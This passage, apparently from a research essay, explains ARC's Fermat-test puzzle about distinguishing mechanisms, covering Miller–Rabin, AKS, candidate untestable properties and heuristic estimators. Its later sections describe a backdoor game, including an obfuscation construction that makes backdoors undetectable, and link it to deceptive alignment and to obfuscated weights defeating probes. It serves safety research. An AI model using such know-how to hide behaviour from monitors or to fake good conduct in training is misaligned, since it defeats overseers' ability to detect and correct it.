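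The pass rate over all n up to some limit is the average share of passing bases. Computing this average doesn't avoid primality, because the formula needs the prime factors of each n and the results still have to be added up. The obvious way to add them is to separate the primes, which contribute a full share each, from the composites, which contribute much less. Lichtman and Pomerance do this for their version of the test. Between 2^35 and 2^36 they count 7.2 × 10^19 passing pairs in which n is prime and 5.0 × 10^14 in which it is composite. The first count gives the rate of about 1/ln n, and it comes from a list of primes.

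The calculation for the composites also separates them from the primes, although it never factors a number or runs a primality test. It starts with a 1 for every odd number in the range. Then, for each prime p, it multiplies the entry for every multiple of p by the appropriate greatest common divisor. The entries that are still 1 at the end belong to the primes.

One could instead try to estimate the average without separating cases, by applying the presumption of independence to the formula. The share of passing bases is a product with one factor for each prime. The factor is 1 if the prime p doesn't divide n, and (1 + gcd(p − 1, n − 1))/p, which is usually small, if p divides n once. If the factors were independent, the average share would be the product of their averages. For a large prime p the average factor is close to 1 − 1/p, so the product over primes up to √n is again roughly proportional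 to 1/ln n.

This estimate has the right shape, but only because of the factors 1 − 1/p, whose product is the probability that no prime up to √n divides n, meaning that n is prime. The estimate is badly wrong about composites. The average contribution of the prime 2 is 5/6, of which odd numbers supply 1/2 and even numbers 1/3, so the estimate implies that two fifths of all passes come from even numbers. In reality large even numbers hardly ever pass, because they usually have other large factors that greatly reduce their share of passing bases. For example, twice an odd prime q passes for only 4 of its 2q bases. Correcting the estimate means showing that composites contribute almost nothing, so that nearly all passes come from primes.

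So the exact count seems to restate the division into primes and composites, at least in these uses. This supports Christiano's claim but doesn't prove it, because nobody has shown that every comparably simple argument must rely on that division.

Another way to remove primality is to replace it with the slightly broader property that n passes for every base. By Korselt's criterion, a number n greater than 1 has this property exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. The numbers that qualify are the primes and the Carmichael numbers. The substitution makes almost no difference for the pass rate, because up to 10^24 the two properties differ on only about one number in 3 × 10^15. The obvious way to show that the broader property is common enough is still to count the primes.

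If the explanation is the broader property, 561 passes for the same reason as the prime 563. If it is primality, 561 needs an explanation of its own. ARC treats the two cases as distinct because the condition holds trivially for a prime, where the only prime factor p is n itself and so p − 1 equals n − 1, whereas for a Carmichael number several different values of p − 1 all happen to divide n − 1. We can't use the pass rate to decide which description is better, since both predict it equally well.

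## Turning the explanation into a test for single inputs

The Fermat test doesn't meet Christiano's fourth condition, because efficient procedures can distinguish primes from the composite numbers that also pass. The example therefore illustrates the puzzle only for someone who, like mathematicians before the 1970s, knows why primes pass but has not discovered the better tests.

### The Miller–Rabin test

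If n is odd and shares no factor with the base a, then n passes the Fermat test exactly when a^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n. Since n − 1 is even, a^(n − 1) is the square of a^((n − 1)/2). So if n passes, the remainder of a^((n − 1)/2) is a "square root of 1," meaning that its square leaves a remainder of 1. The test that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed checks which square root it is.

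If n is an odd prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1, which mathematicians write as −1 because it is one less than a multiple of n. This is because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A composite number can divide the product without dividing either factor. For example, 6 is a square root of 1 modulo 35 because 6² = 35 + 1, but 5 divides 6 − 1 and 7 divides 6 + 1.

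*Lecture Notes on Primality Testing* (2007) gives the procedure for an odd number n in roughly this form:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is an odd number R.
2. Pick a random base a. If it shares a factor with n, then n is composite.
3. Compute the remainder of a^R, and keep squaring until the exponent reaches n − 1.
4. If the last remainder is not 1, n is composite. If it is 1, find the first 1 in the sequence and look at the remainder just before it. If that remainder is not −1, n is composite.

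In every other case n passes, including when the whole sequence consists of 1s.

For the Carmichael number 561, n − 1 is 560 = 16 × 35, so R is 35. The table gives the remainders for base 2, and the remainders when the same powers are divided by each prime factor of 561.

| Power | Divided by 561 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2^70 | 166 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
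| 2^140 | 67 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2^280 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remainder before the first 1 is 67. Its square is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1, and 561 is therefore composite. The last three columns show how this happens. The remainder reaches 1 after one squaring for the primes 3 and 11, but only after three for 17. At 2^140 it is 1 for 3 and 11 and −1 for 17. The Fermat test uses only the final power, where the remainder is 1 for all three primes.

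We can also read off a factor. Since 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17, we get 561 = 33 × 17. This works for every Carmichael number that the procedure exposes by finding a square root of 1, so the test can reveal the structure that made the number pass.

Some bases are misleading. For example, 561 passes with base 101 because 101^35 leaves a remainder of 560 on division by 561, which is equivalent to −1 modulo 561. But only 10 of the bases from 1 to 560 mislead in this way, and *Primality Tests* (Klappenecker, 2018) states that for any odd composite number, at least 75% of bases expose it.

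*Lecture Notes on Primality Testing* proves a weaker bound of one half for odd composites that are not powers of a single prime. Among the exponents R, 2R, 4R and so on, let s be the largest for which some base gives −1. Every misleading base must then give 1 or −1 when raised to the power s. Because n is a product of two numbers with no common factor, there is a base y for which y^s leaves −1 on division by one of them and 1 on division by the other, so it leaves neither 1 nor −1 on division by n. Multiplying a misleading base by y gives a base that exposes n, and different misleading bases give different products, so at most half of the bases mislead.

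Given the 75% figure, the probability that a composite number passes with all 30 random bases is below 1 in 10^18. This holds for each composite number separately, so someone who picks n to fool the test gains nothing, as long as the bases are chosen at random afterwards. In the Fermat test, by contrast, additional bases don't help with a Carmichael number that has only large prime factors.

### The Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena test

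A different extension of the Fermat test is based on the proof that primes pass. In the expansion of (a + 1)^p, the prime p divides every middle coefficient. If we replace the 1 with a symbol X, we can check the coefficients individually:

(a + X)^n = a + X^n,

where both sides keep only the remainder of each coefficient on division by n. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, prove that if a shares no factor with n, this identity holds exactly when n is prime. If n is composite and q is one of its prime factors, the coefficient of X^q is not a multiple of n. In (1 + X)^561, for example, the coefficient of X^3 is 561 × 560 × 559 / 6, which leaves a remainder of 187 on division by 561.

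This discrepancy disappears if we replace X with any whole number. Because 561 is a Carmichael number, both sides then leave the same remainder when divided by 561. The middle terms add up to a multiple of 561 even though some of their coefficients are not multiples of 561, which cannot happen while X remains a symbol. In the post that introduced the example, ARC attributes the Fermat test's failure on Carmichael numbers to a great deal of cancellation, and this sum is one way to see it.

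The full expansion has n + 1 coefficients, which is far too many when n has a thousand bits. We can avoid this by choosing a small number r and setting X^r = 1. Then X^(r + 1) becomes X, X^(r + 2) becomes X², and so on, so there are never more than r coefficients to store. Repeated squaring gives the result with a number of multiplications proportional to log n.

With r = 3 and a = 1, the left side for 561 becomes

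374 + 375X + 375X².

If 561 were prime, the result would be 1 + X^561, which equals 2 because 561 is a multiple of 3 and so X^561 is 1. The actual result is different, so 561 is composite. But if we set X to 1 in the actual result, the coefficients add up to 1,124, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 561. The Fermat test with base 2 gives the same remainder, which makes 561 look prime.

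The choice of r matters. With r = 1, X is simply 1, and the procedure is the Fermat test with base a + 1. With r = 2, 561 still passes for every a. Agrawal and colleagues prove that for a suitable r and enough values of a, only primes and powers of primes pass, and powers are easy to recognize. Both r and the number of values of a needed are at most polynomial in the length of n, so this gives an efficient deterministic test. Christiano's version instead picks a at random, and a composite n fails with high probability if r is suitable. People mostly use randomized tests such as Miller–Rabin because they are faster.

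### Can a machine find the better test?

Miller–Rabin and the Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena test resemble the Fermat test, but people had to discover them. Christiano asked whether a mechanical procedure could make this kind of discovery. It would receive the code of a function, an explanation of why the function often returns 1, and some advice, which is extra information such as a pointer to structure in the function. It would output a discriminator, an efficient algorithm that determines which mechanism was responsible for a given passing input. Given the Fermat test, the explanation in terms of primes, and suitable advice, the procedure should output a true primality test.

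In this formulation, the advice must be shorter than the function and the explanation together. Without a limit, the advice could be a complete primality test, and the procedure could copy it. The procedure must also be general. If its designer built in the fact that 1 has only two square roots when n is prime, it would succeed on the Fermat test but be no use for other functions.

Even with the limit, the advice might contain the answer. Miller–Rabin is only a few lines longer than the Fermat test, so if the explanation includes a proof that primes are common, Miller–Rabin could easily be shorter than the function plus the explanation. Christiano's post has a stricter version, in which specifying the stronger test takes fewer additional parameters than the Fermat test itself. He imagined advice that identifies certain parts of the Fermat test to randomize.

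The Fermat test already computes some of the numbers needed. Suppose a program computes 2^561 modulo 561 by reading the exponent from its leading binary digit, squaring at each step and multiplying by 2 whenever the next digit is 1. It goes through the exponents 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280 and 561, and the remainders at 35, 70, 140 and 280 are 263, 166, 67 and 1. Very short advice could point to these remainders. It would also have to supply the rule that the remainder before the first 1 should be −1, and someone who doesn't know why this rule holds for primes would find no hint of it in the code.

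The step to the Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena test looks more mechanical, because it replaces a number with a polynomial and leaves the rest of the calculation almost unchanged. Christiano thought a short representation was particularly plausible for this test, although he did not have one.

Finding short advice would still require some way to recognize it. Random inputs give very little feedback, because the Fermat test is already almost perfect on them. By Kim and Pomerance's bound, a learner given correct labels for random odd numbers up to 10^100 would see, on average, more than 30 million numbers that pass the Fermat test before seeing one that is composite. And if nobody has a reliable test, there may be no correct labels.

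Christiano called the task a tall order. By 1896 mathematicians had both parts of the explanation, Fermat's little theorem and the prime number theorem, but the first efficient tests that work for every number appeared only in the mid-1970s. A general procedure would have to discover such a test using no facts about numbers beyond those in its inputs.

Christiano focused on primality because it seemed the most hopeless case, and a solution would have made him meaningfully more optimistic that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. He did not think it would settle whether this is true for neural networks. Even if the stronger test has a short description, gradient descent, which trains a network through small repeated adjustments, may find the Fermat test much more easily than the stronger one.

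He also considered that the example might be misleading. Primes and Carmichael numbers might not be distinct mechanisms in the relevant sense, in which case a failure to separate them automatically would be little evidence about other functions. Both kinds of number share the broader property of passing for every base, which gives some support to this suspicion, but nobody can settle the matter without a formal definition of mechanism.

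### Three meanings of telling mechanisms apart

In a comment on the post, collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish between mechanisms" can mean either that a discriminator exists or that there is an efficient way to construct one from the function. In reply, Christiano added a version with advice.

| Notion | What has to exist | The case of the Fermat test |
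|---|---|---|
| Existence | An efficient discriminator for the function f | Miller–Rabin is one |
| Construction from code | One efficient algorithm that turns the code of any f into a discriminator for f | Neither Benton nor Christiano knew of one |
| Construction with advice | The same, but the algorithm also receives advice that is no harder to learn than f | The question Christiano was trying to answer |

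Requiring an algorithm to construct the test is meaningful only if the same algorithm must handle many functions. If it only had to handle the Fermat test, it could ignore its input and print the code of Miller–Rabin.

If a discriminator can always be constructed from code, then one always exists, but the converse doesn't follow. Discriminators exist for primality, but nobody knows a general method that would have produced them. Benton thought the practical application requires construction, because knowing that a discriminator exists doesn't help someone who has a trained model but no way to find the discriminator.

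Christiano agreed that existence is not enough, but gave two reasons for studying it first. If some function has no discriminator, advice cannot produce one, and he saw this possibility as the main reason to doubt that discriminators can be constructed with advice. And an explanation of why discriminators always exist would probably contain hints about how to build them. He still worried about the gap between existence and construction, so he wanted to solve the harder problem of constructing a discriminator for primality, where one is already known to exist.

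### Obfuscated code

Christiano thought it implausible that a discriminator could always be constructed from a function's code, because programs can be obfuscated. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its outputs stay the same but its code becomes very hard to understand. Suppose someone writes f with a separate routine for each of two mechanisms and then obfuscates it. A discriminator exists, because running the original on x shows which routine returns 1. But an algorithm given only the obfuscated code would have to recover those routines, which a good obfuscator makes infeasible.

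In cryptography, indistinguishability obfuscation means scrambling code so that, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one the scrambled code came from. ARC describes this more loosely as hiding everything about the original algorithm except its input–output behavior, and reports that most cryptographers believe it is possible.

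Even under the precise definition, a discriminator inside a program doesn't help anyone who has only the scrambled code. Suppose program A computes f and also runs a discriminator, whose answer it discards. Program B computes f and has idle steps in place of the discriminator, so it has the same length and the same outputs as A. If an efficient algorithm could extract a working discriminator from scrambled A but not from scrambled B, and we could check its success on a few known cases, we could tell the two scrambled programs apart, which the definition rules out.

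Advice can get around the problem. For an obfuscated program, the natural advice is the original, readable program. Christiano argued that the readable program should be no harder to find than the obfuscated one, so if gradient descent can find the obfuscated program, it can also find the readable one. This is clearly right when a person runs the obfuscator, because that person starts with the readable program. But a trained network may never have had a readable version, so for networks the claim is a conjecture about what gradient descent can find. Christiano noted that his phrase "no harder to learn" was not exactly right.

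### Advice from watching training

ARC's later plan is to collect the advice during training. ARC thinks analyzing a model's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate them. But training changes the weights gradually, so an observer could record each new piece of structure as it appears. This record would serve the same purpose as the original program in the obfuscation example. ARC believes probes need this kind of monitoring to remain reliable against a model optimized to defeat them.

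The hope depends on structure being recognizable when it first appears. If updates gradually built a circuit that was tangled at every stage, a complete record of training would contain all the information about how the circuit arose but might be no easier to interpret than the final weights.

It is also unclear what form the advice should take. ARC's best guess involves certain kinds of compression. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all of the network's weights. But running that program means repeating the training, so ARC suggests that the advice could be a sequence of programs that starts with this one, each longer and faster than the last.

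ARC admits that many of these thoughts are half-baked and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It would regard continued failure to find good toy examples as a huge red flag. In the later plan, the immediate purpose of the advice is instead to improve an estimate of how often a model behaves in some way, such as causing a catastrophe. A discriminator for single inputs is an optional addition.

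### What it costs to find an explanation

Both approaches assume that the extra information is not much harder to find than the function itself. ARC argued for this in the case of explanations. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to check one, they could search for explanations with the same methods they use to find models, because the search would have a measurable objective.

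The simplest version of the argument assumes that an explanation is no longer than the model. Suppose a model takes b bits to write down and someone finds it by trying every string of b bits. This takes up to 2^b attempts. If the explanation also fits into b bits, finding it takes at most another 2^b attempts, so the total number at most doubles. (This assumes that the search for the explanation can start once the model is known. Trying every combination of a model and an explanation would take up to 2^(2b) attempts.)

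ARC's example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. An explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output might also need up to 175 billion parameters. No person could understand such an explanation, but it doesn't have to be readable for a search algorithm to use it.

Training does not try every possible model, so the argument needs adapting. In a local search, each step tries small random changes and keeps those that improve the model. Suppose we already have a good explanation of the current model. For the explanation to stay good, it must be possible to repair it after each step with a change no larger than the change to the model. ARC thinks that if this works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent, which is more complicated to analyze.

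The assumption about length is false in general. ARC's counterexample is the game of life, whose rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. Some regularity in the game's behavior might be explainable only in terms of a particular pattern of 250 cells. If each cell takes one bit, the pattern is 50 bits longer than the rules, and an exhaustive search for it takes about 10^15 times as many attempts as a search for the rules. With larger patterns, the gap can grow without limit.

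Gliders show why such an explanation may still take little compute to find. ARC treats the glider explanation as longer than the rules, but gliders can produce a noticeable correlation between two distant sensors only if they often form by chance. At the rate ARC estimates, we should expect to find one in about 25,000 cells. A simulation large enough to show the correlation has to generate far more cells. Someone who uses as much compute to examine random patches as the simulation uses to generate them will therefore find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them.

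A very rare pattern would be much harder to find, but it would also have little effect on the correlation. A specified arrangement of 250 cells appears at a given place in a purely random grid with probability 1 in 2^250, so it can noticeably affect the correlation only if the rules of the game make it much more common. In that case, we could also find it by running the rules.

The general claim is that finding an explanation takes at most about as much computation as finding the model and running it. The length argument covers the computation for finding the model, and the glider argument covers the computation for running it. ARC calls this the key conjecture and says only that it looks plausible and that no clear counterexample has been found. No one has proved that every explanation falls under one of these arguments or a combination of them. The search also needs a way to score candidates,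 which requires the formal definition that ARC was still looking for. For example, once a glider appears on the screen, the search must still determine that it accounts for the signals.

The conjecture also leaves open whether an explanation will distinguish individual cases. ARC gives a deliberately simple example of one that does. Suppose a model predicts that a human face will appear on camera, and researchers find a neuron that is active when the model represents a person in front of the camera. If the neuron really tracks this, they can read it on any single input to tell a real face from a tampered camera. No step of the Fermat test computes whether n is prime, so the explanation in terms of primes provides no similar value to read. For 561, the remainder 67 is evidence that it is composite, but only someone who knows that a prime would never produce this remainder can use it.

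## Candidates for a property that truly cannot be tested

ARC's "plan A" in 2022 was the conjecture that some efficient procedure can always tell two sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. A function that met all four of Christiano's conditions would refute this conjecture, but the Fermat test does not meet all four.

### Reasons for and against the conjecture

Christiano guessed there was maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, such as interference with the cameras that watch the diamond. The other 80% includes the possibility that the conjecture is true only in versions that define "distinct" so narrowly that tampering doesn't count. He considered 20% high enough to keep working on the question until someone ruled the conjecture out.

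He gave two pieces of evidence in favor. It would be odd for a circuit to have hidden structure that affects its output but can't be detected, and every example he knew of had a discriminator, including primality, the closest to an exception.

However, the conjecture is a claim about all circuits, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. Christiano had seen nothing much like it before. He didn't give much weight to the lack of counterexamples, because people can't search for them effectively without a precise statement of what would count as one. He also knew of circuits that respond to a structure without making it explicit, which weakens the intuition that hidden structure should be detectable.

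Benton also suspected that the conjecture is false in general. But he thought it had to be true of sensor tampering for there to be any chance of aligning a system that might tamper, since otherwise no efficient algorithm could tell good outcomes from faked ones. He therefore hoped that sensor tampering has some special feature that makes it easier to detect.

It may be impossible to prove that a counterexample works, even if the conjecture is false. Suppose that whenever x has φ, there is a short proof of this that can be checked quickly, just as a list of factors proves that a number is composite. Proving that φ has no efficient test would then also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. A realistic counterexample will therefore probably depend on an unproven assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Such a counterexample would still meet the standard in Christiano's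 post, which is only that no discriminator is known.

One reader of the post suggested hiding the mechanisms behind a cryptographic hash function similar to SHA-256. Let f hash x, take two five-bit numbers y and z from the result, and return 1 if y = y × z. This happens when y is 0 or z is 1, which covers 63 of the 1,024 possible pairs, or about 6% of inputs. Someone who sees only what f returns, and doesn't know the hash function, can't tell which reason applied. But as the reader also pointed out, a discriminator can use f's code, which contains the hash function, to compute y and z.

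The other candidates below fail for less obvious reasons. Christiano proposed the one about matchings. The rest, and the checks against his four conditions, don't come from his post or the replies, but they use only standard facts from algebra and cryptography.

### Perfect matchings

Suppose each of 1,000 workers can do only some of 1,000 jobs. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job they can do. To find out whether one exists, we make a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. We enter a random number wherever the worker can do the job and 0 everywhere else, then compute the determinant. The determinant is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of one product for each way of pairing each row with a different column. A product is nonzero only if its pairing is a perfect matching, so a nonzero determinant proves that a perfect matching exists, but it doesn't show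 which workers get which jobs. There are far too many products to list, but a standard elimination method finds their sum in fewer than a billion steps.

To turn this into a candidate, Christiano let f return 1 when the determinant is 0. The property φ is that there is no perfect matching, which forces the determinant to be 0. In his example, φ holds for 1% of tables. The determinant can also be 0 when there are perfect matchings, if their products happen to cancel. For example, if two workers can both do both jobs, and the entries are 2 and 3 in the first row and 4 and 6 in the second, the determinant is 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0. Such coincidences are very rare if the random numbers come from a large range, so φ explains almost every pass, as with the Fermat test.

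The fourth condition fails because fast algorithms can find a perfect matching whenever one exists. Another test, which barely changes f, is to replace the nonzero entries with new random numbers and recompute the determinant. It will still be 0 if there is no perfect matching, but if it was 0 by coincidence, it will almost certainly become nonzero. In the small example, changing the 6 to a 5 gives a determinant of −2.

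The third condition fails too, at least if the positions of the nonzero entries are random. For 1% of tables to have no perfect matching, about 1.21% of the entries must be nonzero. The expected number of rows and columns that contain only zeros is then

2,000 × (1 − 0.0121)^1000 ≈ 0.01,

so about 1% of tables have a worker who can do nothing or a job that nobody can do. The next simplest obstacle, two workers who can do only the same single job (or two jobs that only the same worker can do), is more than 2,000 times rarer. An argument that considers only empty rows and columns therefore accounts for nearly the whole pass rate without mentioning matchings, and anyone can check a table for an empty row.

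### The Jacobi symbol

Cryptography offers properties that are much harder to test. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, p and q, and let a be a random number below N that shares no factor with it. The Jacobi symbol of a modulo N, which is 1 or −1, is the product of a sign for p and a sign for q. The sign for p is +1 if some square leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, and −1 if none does. The sign for q is defined the same way. Although the definition uses p and q, a procedure similar to Euclid's algorithm for common divisors computes the symbol quickly from a and N alone.

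Let f return 1 when the symbol is 1. This happens if both signs are +1, in which case a is a square modulo N, or if both are −1. For N = 21 = 3 × 7, the symbol is 1 for six of the 12 possible values of a. Both signs are +1 for 1, 4 and 16, and both are −1 for 5, 17 and 20. Cryptographers widely believe that if N is large and its factors are secret, no efficient procedure can tell these two cases apart noticeably better than by guessing.

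If φ is "a is a square modulo N," then φ holds for a quarter of inputs, f returns 1 whenever φ holds, and nobody knows an efficient test for φ. The pass rate is one half, the lowest possible for a property that covers a quarter of inputs and is this hard to test. For a property that covers a tenth of inputs, the lowest was 0.2.

The problem is the third condition. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, so if b is any number with symbol −1, multiplying by b flips the sign of every a's symbol. Different values of a give different products, so exactly as many numbers have symbol 1 as have symbol −1. For N = 21, multiplying by b = 2 takes 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20 to 2, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 19, the six numbers with symbol −1. This argument gives the exact pass rate without counting squares or separating the two cases. The rate is also unsurprising, since one half is the default estimate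 for a single bit.

Christiano has asked whether, when a heuristic argument treats two cases separately, there is always either an efficient way to tell them apart or a better argument that unites them. For the Jacobi symbol, a unifying argument exists. This suggests that the two cases aren't really distinct mechanisms, even though they look distinct in the definition.

A biased version is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes, each of which is 1 mod 4 with probability 0.9 and 3 mod 4 with probability 0.1. The input is the product N, and f returns 1 if N is 1 mod 4. This happens if both primes are 1 mod 4, with probability 0.81, or if both are 3 mod 4, with probability 0.01. Let φ be the property that both primes are 1 mod 4. Testing φ without the factors means deciding whether −1 is a square modulo N, which is a special case of the problem cryptographers believe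 to be hard. φ accounts for almost 99% of the cases where f returns 1, and f returns 1 with probability 0.82, well above the default of one half.

Even so, a single argument covers both cases. Each prime gets a score of +1 if it leaves a remainder of 1 and −1 if it leaves 3. The average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the score of N is the product of the two primes' scores, so its average is 0.64. The pass rate is therefore (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82, which is exactly right. This argument uses how often each prime leaves 1, but never uses the event that both do. Someone could object that it only breaks φ into two parts, and Christiano's conditions aren't precise enough to decide whether that counts as avoiding φ. The example also requires that f receive only N. If the input were the coin flips used to pick the primes, as in Christiano's description, anyone could reconstruct p and q and test φ immediately.

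### Outputs of a pseudorandom generator

We might instead start with a property that is as hard to test as possible. A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient procedure can distinguish from a truly random one. Let the seeds have 253 bits and the outputs 256 bits, and let φ be the property of being an output. At most 2^253 of the 2^256 possible strings are outputs, so φ holds for at most an eighth of inputs.

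Now suppose f is efficient and returns 1 on every output of the generator. If f returned 1 on only 90% of random strings, we could use it to break the generator. Given 100 strings that are either all outputs or all random, we would run f on each. If they were outputs, f would return 1 on all of them. If they were random, this would happen with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The same method works for any rate noticeably below 100%, although a rate closer to 100% requires more strings. So if the generator is secure, f must return 1 on nearly all inputs.

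At least seven eighths of inputs don't have φ, and nearly all of them pass anyway, so φ explains almost nothing about why f returns 1. Someone could still prove that every output of the generator passes and use this as evidence that nearly every string does. This is closer to sampling than to an explanation, because it treats the outputs as representative of strings in general and gives no reason why the other strings pass.

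The same is true of strings that began with three zeros before they were scrambled, provided the scrambling hides those bits completely. More generally, if no efficient procedure can distinguish inputs with φ from random inputs, then an efficient f can't either, so if it accepts every input with φ, it must accept almost all inputs.

A real counterexample therefore needs a property φ that f tests only partially. Many inputs must fail the test, and failing must prove that an input lacks φ, but no efficient procedure can exist for telling which of the passing inputs have φ. The Jacobi symbol meets these conditions, since a symbol of −1 proves that a isn't a square, while a symbol of 1 leaves an even chance that it is. It still isn't a counterexample, because we can explain its pass rate without counting squares.

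Even a successful example from number theory might have little bearing on trained models. Christiano suggested that cases like the Fermat test may be possible only because being prime has no interesting internal structure and is more like a raw fact about the world. Such cases might not arise if a model has a detailed mechanical understanding of what it predicts.

### The backdoor game

The nearest proven results concern backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a function that makes it behave differently on a special input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker and a defender:

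1. The attacker picks a distribution over inputs and a function f from a given class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a second function, f*, from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

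The defender sees the full description of the function, and the class is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, f could return 1 only on x*, and f* could return 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

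If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and on how varied the class is. Christiano and colleagues measure variety by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender's chance of winning approaches 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender can win by learning from a few examples what f probably returns on the given input, repeating this with new examples, and taking a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger. This strategy is efficient if the class can be learned efficiently.

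#### Decision trees

For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender can win without learning anything. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defense follows the input to its leaf and raises an alarm if the leaf is too deep.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after d checks in f and after d* checks in f*. Every input that agrees with the trigger on all the checked bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on all of these inputs. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(d + d*) of all inputs, so 1/2^(d + d*) can't exceed ε. If ε is 1/2^60, for example, d + d* is at least 60, so at least one of the two leaves is at depth 30 or more. But if f has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches one that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^30, about one in a million. The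 deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computes its output on the given input, without running the function on any others. This is the kind of discriminator the conjecture requires, but the idea doesn't transfer easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the natural extension to logical formulas, which is to look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The original function returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the altered one also returns 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so they differ on a single input. Yet in Read's version of the altered formula, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. If we rewrite the formula to compute "every bit except the last is 1" as a separate step,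 the trigger is easy to spot, because that step is true for only one in 2^(n − 1) inputs.

#### General circuits

For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Neither assumption has been proved, but cryptographers have built an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about hard problems.

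The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it to get f. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that computes the same outputs everywhere except at x*. The attacker then builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and has the opposite of f(x*) hard-coded as its output at x*, and obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

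The proof compares f and f* with an intermediate circuit that uses the punctured key but has the correct output at x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so after obfuscation nobody can efficiently tell the two apart. It differs from f* only in the bit stored for x*. Someone with only the punctured key can't predict that bit, so reversing it makes no detectable difference.

This is a strong negative result about the game, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. Any particular f* has a very simple discriminator, which checks whether the input equals x*. The theorem rules out a single efficient algorithm that works for every circuit, given only the circuit and an input. In Benton's terms, it is evidence against constructing discriminators from code, but it doesn't rule out constructing them with advice. Christiano and colleagues point out that the original key would make the trigger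 easy to detect, since the defender could compute the correct output and compare.

The backdoor also doesn't meet all four conditions for an untestable φ. It affects only one of the 2^n inputs, so it has a negligible effect on how often f* returns 1 and can be left out of any argument about the pass rate.

The result for decision trees doesn't prove the conjecture either. It applies to one simple class of functions, with uniformly random inputs and a trigger that the attacker can't choose. ARC was interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that what the theorems show about deceptive alignment is limited by how strong the analogy is. A trained model's bad behavior might not have a random trigger. But people who train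 a model can observe the process, so Christiano and colleagues recommend studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

It is also unclear at what point between decision trees and general circuits efficient defense becomes impossible. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, so a defense would probably have to examine the circuit's structure, as the one for decision trees does.

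## How a heuristic argument is judged

Christiano's third condition is that no similarly simple argument leaves φ out, so applying it requires comparing arguments. So far these comparisons have relied on intuition. For the Jacobi symbol, pairing up the inputs seemed clearly better than counting squares, but for the product of two biased primes it was unclear whether scoring each prime separately avoids φ. A formal standard would have to determine what estimate an argument supports and how well the argument explains the result. ARC has an incomplete proposal for each.

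### Heuristic estimators

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described heuristic estimators by analogy with proof checkers. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity Y, such as the pass rate of a circuit, and a set of arguments π₁, π₂ and so on. It returns a number, written G(Y | π₁, π₂, …), as its best guess at Y given those arguments. Like a proof checker, it must be efficient and does not look for arguments of its own. But it returns an estimate even with no arguments. It accepts a set of arguments because no single heuristic argument is final. If Alice has a reason to think Y is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimator must combine both reasons.

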